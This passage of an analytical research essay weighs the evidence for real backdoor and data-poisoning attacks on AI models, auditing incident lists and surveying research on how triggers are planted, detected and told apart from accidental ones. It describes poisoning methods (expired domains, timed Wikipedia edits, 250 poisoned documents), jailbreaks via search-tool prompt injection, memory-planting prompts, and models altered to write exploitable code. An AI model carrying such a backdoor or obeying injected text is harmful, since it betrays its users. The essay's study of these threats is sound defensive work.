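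The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a second jailbreak from around the same time, in which Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny explained that the prompt made the model's search tool fetch text that Pliny had placed online months before. Some observers called this poisoned training data too, but Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as a prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories. The DeepSeek jailbreak, also by Pliny and with similar results, would be a prompt injection too if R1 had in fact been able to search the web.

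Suppose that DeepSeek did train on the repository. It would still be an odd sort of planted backdoor, because Pliny published the prompts openly, where DeepSeek's staff and users could read them. And the person who typed the trigger wanted the unrestricted answer, so it's hard to identify a victim apart from DeepSeek's reputation. The interesting part would be that one hobbyist's text had got through a major developer's filters and changed a model that the public uses. (R1 also writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain political subjects, but nobody has shown that anyone planted that behaviour.)

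### What the lists of incidents contain

Several publications collect cases like these and present them as evidence that attackers already poison or backdoor models. Each case is worth checking, because later writers tend to repeat the main claim.

Hershkovitz lists four "real-world" case studies, including Tay and the Pravda network. In another, from 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed that an attacker could time Wikipedia edits to land in the copies developers download, and could buy expired web domains to replace images in large datasets. Controlling 0.01% of a dataset would have cost about $60. Hershkovitz introduces this as the work of "technically sophisticated adversaries", but the researchers were demonstrating a weakness. In the remaining case, a 2018 study, researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The predicted dose changed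 by 93% on average for three quarters of the patients in the dataset, but no real patient received an altered dose.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents on public model repositories to contractors and firms with links to states. This would be the memorandum's most important claim if true, but its footnote cites experimental papers, surveys of attacks and a law journal article, and no incident reports.

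TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, focuses on backdoored models and says that real incidents have highlighted the risk. It lists four demonstrations and four case studies. Among the demonstrations, only the 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues involves a trigger in the weights. Another, EvilModel, hid malware in the weights, and a third is a contest in matching manipulated images, which wasn't an attack.

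None of the four case studies involves backdoored model weights used against a victim. One covers the malicious files JFrog found. TrendAI lists their impact as compromised developer environments, a much firmer claim than JFrog's findings support. Another covers a fake software package that stole data from people installing PyTorch, and a third covers prompt injection in general.

The fourth comes from an entry in MITRE's catalogue. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of that entry, labels it an exercise by Trend Micro's own researchers. They found more than 8,000 exposed storage systems, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents, and over 1,000 AI models inside them. In its announcement of the entry, Trend Micro wrote that such a compromise "could" poison a model's development, but TrendAI's table presents it as something that happened, with attackers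 exploiting poorly secured storage systems so that backdoored models spread through trusted channels.

MITRE labels every case in its catalogue as either an incident or an exercise, but many people who cite the catalogue are less careful. In August 2026, EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, credited it with 57 "real-world" case studies. Of the 13 consecutive cases numbered 42 to 54, eight are exercises. The other five are incidents involving malware or tampered software, such as a fake email tool that sent its maker a copy of every message. MITRE describes one of the five, SesameOp, as a "backdoor", but it is malware that received its orders through OpenAI's service, and the model had no hidden rule. When a case does involve a model's weights, as in PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a copy of another MITRE entry, again a researcher plants false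 facts in the model to show that it's possible.

| List | Entries | Demonstrations or exercises | Influence campaigns | Malware or tampered software | Other | Backdoor in the weights used on a victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershkovitz, case studies | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Tay) | 0 |
| TrendAI, case studies | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 (prompt injection) | 0 |
| MITRE, cases 42 to 54 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

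The same substitution appears in shorter pieces. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says the threat is no longer theoretical, citing malware in a popular Hugging Face repository and a laboratory study of medical misinformation, but neither is a case of an attacker poisoning a model that people use.

### The result as of mid-2026

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use, which gives a rough check on these readings. In *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a staged attack or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

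In the July 2026 version of the catalogue, poisoning a model's weights is rated only "Demonstrated", while hiding malware in a model file is rated "Realized". The broader category that contains both, manipulating a model, is also rated "Realized", which could easily mislead a hasty reader into thinking that weight poisoning is too. Poisoning training data is also rated "Realized", but MITRE defines that technique to cover bias, errors and general damage as well as backdoors, so an incident like Tay would be enough for that rating.

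MITRE can only grade what people publish or submit. Still, a well-documented backdoor attack on real users should have changed MITRE's grade for poisoned weights, and none had by July 2026. Matsuoka's review, which ran to 5 August 2026, also found no complete case, though it used a stricter standard.

None of the seven cases below passes all five tests. None would pass even without the requirement for a victim, because PoisonGPT has no known users and the DeepSeek claim lacks evidence that the repository changed the weights.

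| Case | In the weights | Depends on a trigger | Planted without users' knowledge | In use by outsiders | Trigger used against someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, JFrog (2024) | No | No | Sometimes; one page carried a warning | Possibly | No trigger |
| Malicious files, ReversingLabs (2025) | No | No | Yes | Not shown | No trigger |
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Yes | Only if the subject of a question counts | Partly; the page gave half a warning | Not shown | No |
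| Tay (2016) | Unclear | No | No, it happened in public | Yes | No trigger |
| Pravda network | Not shown | No | Covert campaign, but no planted rule shown | Yes | No trigger |
| Poison Fountain (2026) | Not shown | No | No, the campaign is public | Not shown | No trigger |
| Jailbreak prompt in DeepSeek's R1 (2025) | Possible, not shown | Not tested | Doubtful; the prompts were public | Yes | No clear victim |

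## Three explanations for the scarcity of known cases

The lack of a confirmed case has at least three possible explanations. Attackers may rarely use backdoors, they may use them without anyone noticing, or the people who discover them may keep quiet. More than one could be true. For example, criminals might ignore backdoors while an intelligence agency plants a few that nobody finds. If attackers rarely use backdoors, expensive defences are mostly a waste of money for now. If attackers use them unnoticed, the same defences might be badly needed. If people are keeping quiet, the evidence already exists and researchers could get some of it by asking.

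### Cheaper ways to attack

The argument that attackers rarely use backdoors rests on the assumptions that they choose the easiest method that works and that something easier than a backdoor is usually available. Someone who wants passwords can send phishing emails, and someone who wants an agent to run a command can hide the instruction on a web page. A backdoor attacker has to alter a model, get people to use it and often deliver the trigger. Few companies give outsiders much access to their models or data, according to the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues.

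The best evidence about attackers' choices concerns adversarial examples. Researchers usually design these with gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to an input would change the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database for attackers outside research who do the same and found no sign of any. They then examined data from a security company whose deep learning detector for phishing websites could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a close look at a few of the others revealed tricks known for decades. Simple methods also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, where the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

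The 9,000 pages would not include a really successful attack, because the detector would have been confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of a talk on the work that they couldn't prove their point yet, but nobody seems to have found a counterexample since. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes a "striking absence of documented cases" in which attackers used gradients to cause harm in a working system. By then, more than 7,700 works on adversarial examples in image classification had cited the 2013 paper that made such examples famous.

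Meanwhile, simple attacks keep working. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) summarised findings from the security company Barracuda about emails that got past filters because the senders had hidden harmless text in them. Companies have also found an easy way to try to influence AI assistants. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant promotional messages in assistants' memories. Some were instructions to treat a brand as a trusted source or recommend it first. A company could try to get the same result by poisoning training data, but it would have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

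The comparison with adversarial examples is imperfect for two reasons. Attackers avoid gradients partly because they usually can't see inside the target model, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out for systems that detect network intrusions. Someone who uploads a backdoored model controls the whole model, so they don't have this problem. A backdoor can also give an attacker lasting access, unlike a trick that gets one email past a filter.

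In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the economic argument from the defender's side. They ask when a company should pay for a robust model, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate. In their example, the ordinary model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its predictions involve an attack, and all errors cost the same. Even if the robust model stopped every attack and cost nothing extra to train, it would be worth having only if it were at least 94.05% accurate. With fewer attacks, the required accuracy would be higher. For poisoning, which includes backdoors, they put the rate of attacks at about zero for an average company.

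The researchers also looked for real cases, mainly in MITRE's catalogue. After they dropped cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, eight remained. None was a poisoning attack by someone with limited knowledge of the model, although they had looked specifically for one. But their rate of about zero is a judgement, and if it rests partly on the lack of known cases, it can't also explain that lack. They also argue that an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. That argument is less persuasive if a few hundred documents are enough.

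If attackers avoid backdoors, a good search of public models should find almost none, and the tools that police seize from criminals should include plenty of phishing kits but no backdoored models. This explanation would be much less likely if a random sample of popular models contained several planted backdoors, or if researchers found a group of web pages that all pair the same odd phrase with the same strange behaviour.

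### A search for poisoned data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the few searches for past attacks. Hershkovitz lists their demonstration with expired web domains and Wikipedia edits among his real-world cases. Carlini and colleagues began by asking how an attacker would get poisoned material into a large dataset, a question earlier researchers had mostly skipped.

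Publishers usually release large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so people who want the images download them from those addresses, sometimes years later. Buying expired domains helps an attacker only if people still do this. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted only visitors who asked for nearly all of the listed images on those domains and for little else there, and still found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served no images, so they poisoned nothing.)

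The Wikipedia method works because the copying follows a predictable schedule, and a malicious edit stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated, based on the schedule and how quickly editors undo vandalism, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale, though.

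Someone could have been buying expired domains for years to poison image datasets, so Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of it. They treated a domain as suspicious if both its owner and its images had changed since the dataset came out. For a dataset of 3.3 million images, they had the originals to compare with and found one such domain. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison produced two more candidates, but neither had really changed owner. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, more than four million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

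This is better evidence than an empty incident database, because the researchers knew what an attack would look like and looked where it would be. But they could still have missed many malicious domains. If they had checked 3,000 changed domains at random and found nothing, about one in 1,000 could still have been malicious, or some 4,000 domains. The comparison for LAION-400M also ended in August 2022, and the method would have missed anyone who altered images on a site they had always owned.

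Carlini and colleagues suggest that nobody had poisoned a large web dataset because earlier research didn't explain how to insert the poisoned data. That explanation stopped applying when they published two methods for doing so. Six of the datasets have since added a way to detect replaced images, which provides partial protection, but three newer ones were released without it.

### The falling price of planting a backdoor

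The argument that backdoors are too difficult to plant has become harder to make. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so a larger model, which trains on more data, would need more poisoned documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training language models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the usual amount of clean text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

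They then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the continuations' perplexity, or how unpredictable they were. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, models of every size ended above 200, but with 100, the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

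A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. They acknowledge that more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents, and that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack because they left out realistic post-training. Their experiments also start with the poisoned documents already in the training data. A real attacker would probably have to publish more than 250 documents, because developers filter what they collect.

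Other results weaken the objection about gibberish. Souly and colleagues' model answers harmful requests only after a trigger. When they built it, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents would also have been useful to an attacker, and some survived post-training.

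Altering a finished model is cheaper still. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that a demonstration on five open models cost about $30 in computing. All five models added a harmless marker to every fix they wrote for the Linux kernel and never added it to other code. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed less than $100 and about an hour to make an open model reliably write code that attackers could exploit.

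Whether these prices change what attackers do depends on whether planting a backdoor was ever the expensive part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that encourage attackers to adopt a technique: lower costs, larger scale, less need for skill and better evasion of defences. Phishing emails written by language models seemed to offer all four. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count fell suddenly when a service offering free web domains closed, so writing the emails probably wasn't what had been holding attackers back. Backdoors may be similar. An attacker can get an altered model for $30 but still has to find users for it and get the trigger to them.

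Attackers who have been slow to adopt a technique may still adopt it later. The OECD reports that by July 2026, the attackers who hid harmless text in their phishing emails were using language models to run the campaigns on a larger scale. The lack of backdoor attacks so far is only moderate evidence about the next few years, especially while planting a backdoor takes fewer and fewer resources.

The explanation that attackers have easier alternatives is fairly convincing for criminals who want money soon. It is much less convincing for an intelligence service that wants to stay inside a well-defended organisation for years, because phishing emails and injected prompts are poorly suited to that. Such a service has the strongest reasons to use a backdoor and may also be the hardest attacker to catch.

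### Backdoors that nobody notices

Attackers could be using backdoors unnoticed only if the backdoors are hard to find in a model and people are likely to blame their effects on something else. Both conditions are plausible. TrojAI's detection methods gave uneven results. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented new research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which suggests that defenders had nothing reliable to use before then. Investigators may also be unable to tell a backdoor from a prompt injection using the logs, and they are far more likely to suspect a prompt injection.

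If this explanation is right, backdoors should be discovered late and in clusters, because each real improvement in detection should expose them in models that people have been using for years. Attackers also make mistakes, so a few cases should come to light by accident, perhaps because an outsider sees a backdoor activate or a former employee discloses one. Companies should also have records of some unsolved incidents in which an agent did something harmful and nothing in its input explains why.

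The best evidence against the idea that backdoors exist but go unnoticed would be a large search that found none, using a method that had already found most of the backdoors researchers planted to test it. Real backdoors may be subtler than the planted ones, but if people give that reply after every failed search, no result could count against the idea. Anyone who believes in unnoticed backdoors should therefore say how likely they think a given search is to find one.

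A backdoor that fires every day and costs its victims money will attract investigators even if no scanner can find it. This explanation therefore works much better for backdoors that fire rarely, or haven't fired yet, than for ones already doing a lot of damage.

### Cases that stay inside companies

Companies may also find backdoors and tell nobody, since an announcement might frighten customers or warn the attacker, and there is no settled way to make one. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a scheme for classifying AI security incidents, notes that reporting still lacked practical standards even though legal requirements were on the way. The public AI Incident Database relies on what journalists, users and researchers submit, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains, so a case known only to a company's security staff may never reach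 it.

One way to look for such cases is to ask people anonymously, as *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) did with 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had got around their AI systems or workflows, but only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Three described evasion, in which a changed input produces a wrong answer, though two of the three doubted that it was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. One of their replies was vague. The other was about workers hired to label training data who delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would take their jobs.

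Of the remaining 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

The sabotaged labels are good evidence that companies know of poisoning incidents that never reach the news, but none of the classifiable replies describes a backdoor. Even if all 139 people would have recognised a backdoor and mentioned it, this result would be consistent with about 2% of such people having come across one. That assumption is generous, because only 28.7% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and the nine vague replies could have concerned almost anything. One person refused to take part because of confidentiality, and people with something to hide are probably more likely to refuse. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages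 don't describe the industry as a whole.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and others later combined earlier reports with newly gathered ones, for a total of 32 incidents. They complain that published accounts omit so much about the company and its AI system that nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives. This is a serious problem for identifying backdoors, because a report that leaves out the model and the input can't show whether there was a trigger.

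Secrecy has two weaknesses as the main explanation. First, weak detection limits how many backdoors companies can have found and hidden. Second, many of the people who search for harmful models want publicity. JFrog and ReversingLabs both announced malicious files that may never have hurt anyone, and either would surely have announced a working backdoor in a popular model. Secrecy is more believable when the victim or the model's developer finds the backdoor.

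If secrecy is the main reason so few cases are known, compulsory reporting should produce a sudden batch of them. Confidential interviews should also produce some, especially interviews with people who investigate incidents at model hubs and large AI developers. If those people knew of no cases even when promised anonymity, it would be hard to believe that many are being kept secret.

### How little silence proves

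It may seem that years without a confirmed case must favour the view that attackers rarely use backdoors. How strongly they favour it depends on how likely a case is to become public. Let $N$ be the number of backdoor attacks that have happened and $d$ the chance that any one of them becomes public. If the attacks are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{no public case} \mid N) = (1-d)^N.$$

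We can compare a world with 2 attacks, where attackers rarely use backdoors, to a world with 50, where they use them fairly often. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Probability of silence with 2 attacks | Probability of silence with 50 attacks | How strongly silence favours 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 157 to 1 |
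| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.951 | 1.05 to 1 |

If one attack in ten becomes public, someone who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely and then sees no public cases should end up more than 99% confident in the world with 2 attacks. If only one in 1,000 does, they should be about 51% confident, so they have learned almost nothing from the absence of cases. Discoveries may also not be independent, since a single new scanner could expose many attacks at once. In that case, the absence of public cases before the scanner exists is even less informative.

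The chance $d$ is the chance that somebody finds the backdoor multiplied by the chance that they then publish it. A value of 0.001 could mean that almost nobody finds backdoors, or that victims find half of them and publish one discovery in 500. The public record would look the same in both cases. But if there were 50 attacks and victims found half of them, about 25 organisations would know that they had been attacked, and a confidential survey that reached enough of them could uncover unpublished cases.

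## Telling a planted backdoor from one that arose by accident

An organisation that finds a trigger in its model may still not know whether anyone attacked the model. Ordinary training can accidentally teach a model to give the same wrong answer whenever a certain signal appears. Such an inherent backdoor can do as much damage as a planted one once somebody discovers it, but it isn't a backdoor attack in the full sense because nobody planted it. A program that searches for triggers will often find both kinds of backdoor.

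### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

For *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues downloaded 54 normally trained models from sources they trusted, such as PyTorch's official website. Forty classified images and 14 classified text, for example by sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers then searched these models for the types of triggers used in 20 known backdoor attacks.

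The search is easiest to follow for a patch. If $x$ is the original image, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta,$$

where the mask $m$ determines which pixels change, the pattern $\delta$ supplies the new ones, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A program adjusts the mask and the pattern until the model puts most of the sample images, usually 100 or 300 of them, into a chosen wrong class. A penalty keeps the patch small. The researchers then tried the patch on the whole test set, and accepted it only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding planted attack.

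Every model tested had at least one inherent backdoor, and 315 were found in total. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused about 94% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. One text model misclassified about 90% of film reviews that contained the word "tomatoes".

The total of 315 is a poor measure of how vulnerable the models are, because it depends on how many attack types and target classes the researchers tried. Some of the types also count understandable errors as successes. One mixes in half of a picture from another class, and it worked nearly every time on the CIFAR-10 models, but the altered picture does partly show the other class. By contrast, triggers that slightly warp the lines in a picture succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that this type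 doesn't arise from ordinary training.

They think the training data is the main cause. Triggers they built using three CIFAR-10 models mostly worked more than 70% of the time on other models trained on the same data. When they trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the data, a trigger made for one still worked on the others at least 80% of the time, and all the triggers were mostly blue. Changing the architecture mattered more in some cases. Triggers found on a conventional image network rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design. Smaller training batches cut success rates by about 20 percentage points but didn't remove the backdoors. The backdoors probably arise because models pick up superficial patterns that happen to go with a class in the data.

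These are fairly old results on small models. Tao, Wang and colleagues circulated a first version in 2022 as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, and the text models only sorted text into a few classes. The study shows that a working trigger in an image classifier is poor evidence that someone planted it, but it doesn't show how often a modern language model has an inherent backdoor that would make it, say, run a harmful command.

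### Planted triggers that look natural

A planted backdoor can also be mistaken for an accidental one, because an attacker can choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections. They drew a graph in which each object is a point and each line shows how often two objects appear in the same picture. An object with many strong connections makes a good trigger. Jeans, for example, appear alongside guitars, motorcycles and skateboards.

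These datasets contain the photographs needed for a backdoor but not the backdoor itself, despite what the study's title suggests. Jeans become a trigger when someone gives the pictures that include them a false label. In tests on Open Images, models trained without the false labels never gave the attacker's answer when the trigger object appeared, while models trained with them gave it 68% of the time. The false labels also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79% to 72%.

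An investigator would find no strange patch or sign of editing in the poisoned pictures. The only clue would be the labels, and large public datasets contain plenty of honest labelling mistakes. One wrong label would therefore mean little, but hundreds of pictures of people in jeans, all with the same wrong label, would be hard to explain as carelessness.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a more general argument that planted and natural triggers can't be told apart without further assumptions. It has three premises:

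1. A trigger is a feature like any other, meaning something that some inputs have and others lack, and that a model can connect with an output.
2. A planted trigger can look like a natural feature, and a natural feature can work like a planted trigger.
3. Nobody can describe the natural data precisely enough to say which features belong in it.

If all three hold, a detector that uses only the data cannot tell a planted feature from a natural one without an assumption about the data or the attack.

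The first premise is close to a definition. As evidence for the second, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. The trained model tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. They also showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data classify it as a tennis ball. The hats in their examples look pasted on, but better editing could probably fix that, and Wenger and colleagues' photographs needed no editing.

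The third premise is the most open to question. It is true of photographs in general, but an investigator often knows a good deal about a particular case. If 250 web pages all contain the same meaningless string followed by gibberish, an investigator can suspect that someone planted them without having a complete theory of natural text. The argument therefore rules out a detector that works on every dataset and every attack, but an investigator could still reach a well-supported finding about one model, particularly with evidence from outside the data, such as an attacker's messages.

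Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences already rely on assumptions, for instance that triggers are small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the model, and that each defence fails when its assumption does. They propose a different one, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

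where $g_\phi(k)$ is how well the model does on examples with the feature when $k$ such examples are in the training set. A feature is strong if one more example of it makes a large difference.

The researchers tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with eight planted backdoors, and it held clearly in seven. The eighth had so much poisoned data that the model learned the trigger fully from half of it. Extra examples made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. The assumption held there too once they trained on smaller samples. Their defence also worked well, raising accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85% in one test. But each experiment required training 100,000 small models, and doing the same with large language models would be prohibitively expensive.

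Making this assumption also means giving up on finding out who is responsible. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that if some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could exploit that feature instead, so there is no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That reasoning makes sense if the goal is a safe model, but it doesn't help determine whether there was an attack.

### Looking inside the model

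A few researchers have looked inside the model for signs of a trigger's origin. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) assume that a natural trigger usually consists of features of the class it makes the model predict. For example, a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made one clean model misclassify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

One method first finds the smallest set of neurons that separates two classes, such as hummingbirds and juncos, so that swapping the values of those neurons makes the model classify each bird as the other. It then finds the set that separates ordinary hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the method treats the trigger as natural. Adding the method to an existing scanner removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms on clean models, but also made the scanner miss up to 30% more of the planted backdoors.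 An attacker who knew about the method could probably evade it by using a junco's beak as the trigger.

Results on language models are not much more encouraging. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose planted triggers make them switch to another language. It identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language normally. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the size of the model. The planted rule seems to reuse existing parts of the model, so an investigator shouldn't expect to find a separate part that obviously doesn't belong. However, these models switch languages anyway, and a stranger target behaviour might leave clearer traces.

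A secret key could in principle distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone who holds such a key, whereas anyone can exploit a natural weakness. If police found a working key on a suspect's computer, there would be little doubt that the backdoor was planted deliberately. Without the key, nobody could detect the backdoor by examining the model.

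### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

Among models in real use, DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest case to classify. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have caused the effect.

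The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They used a second language model to rate the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

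R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger words and 27.2% of the time when the code was for the control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

Each description received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers where the baseline would predict about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and if the answers are independent, chance would produce a rise that large about 1.4% of the time. With 120 descriptions to choose from, one or two such rises would be expected by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst scenario, since CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet. CrowdStrike writes that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious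 movement, led to significantly less secure code. Those results would be more convincing than the single figure if they combine many descriptions and CrowdStrike provides the numbers.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several variations on CrowdStrike's experiment, none of which reproduced the effect. In one, the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without trigger words, so a 43% increase was impossible. According to the post, however, CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and the people repeating the experiment had no background in security. Their failure to reproduce the effect is a reason to be less confident in it, but does not refute it.

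If the effect is real, there is some reason to think somebody planted it. The Chinese government might benefit if groups it opposes used insecure software, and it could easily deny causing a small rise in ordinary programming mistakes.

But the behaviour would be a poor means of sabotage. The trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted raised the rate of insecure code from about 15% to 88%, whereas R1's rate rose only from 19% to 27%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning, and a saboteur would be unlikely to want refusals that could alert the victim. The trigger words don't fit a specifically Chinese plot very well either. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, CrowdStrike's earlier tests found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, a group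 that few developers anywhere would want their models to help.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general, which could then have affected its code. When narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks in this way, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

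The evidence for the political behaviour is much better than the evidence for the insecure code. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers differed consistently from those of a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about US politics. Newer DeepSeek models behave similarly. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded criticism of China.

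Even this doesn't prove that anyone intended each refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also finds that Chinese-developed models are sensitive to China's domestic politics, but its design can't show whether regulation or something else is the cause. Intent also has to be judged separately for each behaviour. DeepSeek may well have trained R1 to avoid certain subjects without considering how that would affect the code it writes. On the present evidence, an unintended side effect is considerably more likely than sabotage, and CrowdStrike's results could still be due to chance.

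An experiment could test CrowdStrike's explanation that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and isolated a feature in an R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government and can be turned up or down. If turning it down made code for prompts that mention Tibet as secure as other code, political training would be the likely source of the problem. If the code stayed insecure, CrowdStrike's explanation would look weaker.

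### Evidence that could settle intent

A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it, so an investigator has to look at how the model acquired it. Six kinds of evidence could help, and which of them the investigator can get depends heavily on whether the developer has published the weights.

| Evidence | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually private | Private |
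| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Sometimes published | Private; outsiders can query old versions only while the company offers them |
| Sibling models | Often available, including their internals | Outsiders can compare answers only |
| An implausibly specific trigger | Anyone can search the weights and run unlimited tests | Outsiders can only send prompts |
| A beneficiary | Open to ordinary investigation | Open to ordinary investigation |
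| Upload records | File history is often public; the hub holds the account details | The company holds the access logs |

Training data may be the most direct evidence of planting. A set of documents that all pair the same odd phrase with the same odd behaviour would be strong evidence, especially if they came from the same few accounts. But clean data doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the person who trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a trainer can follow the agreed procedure and still hide a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

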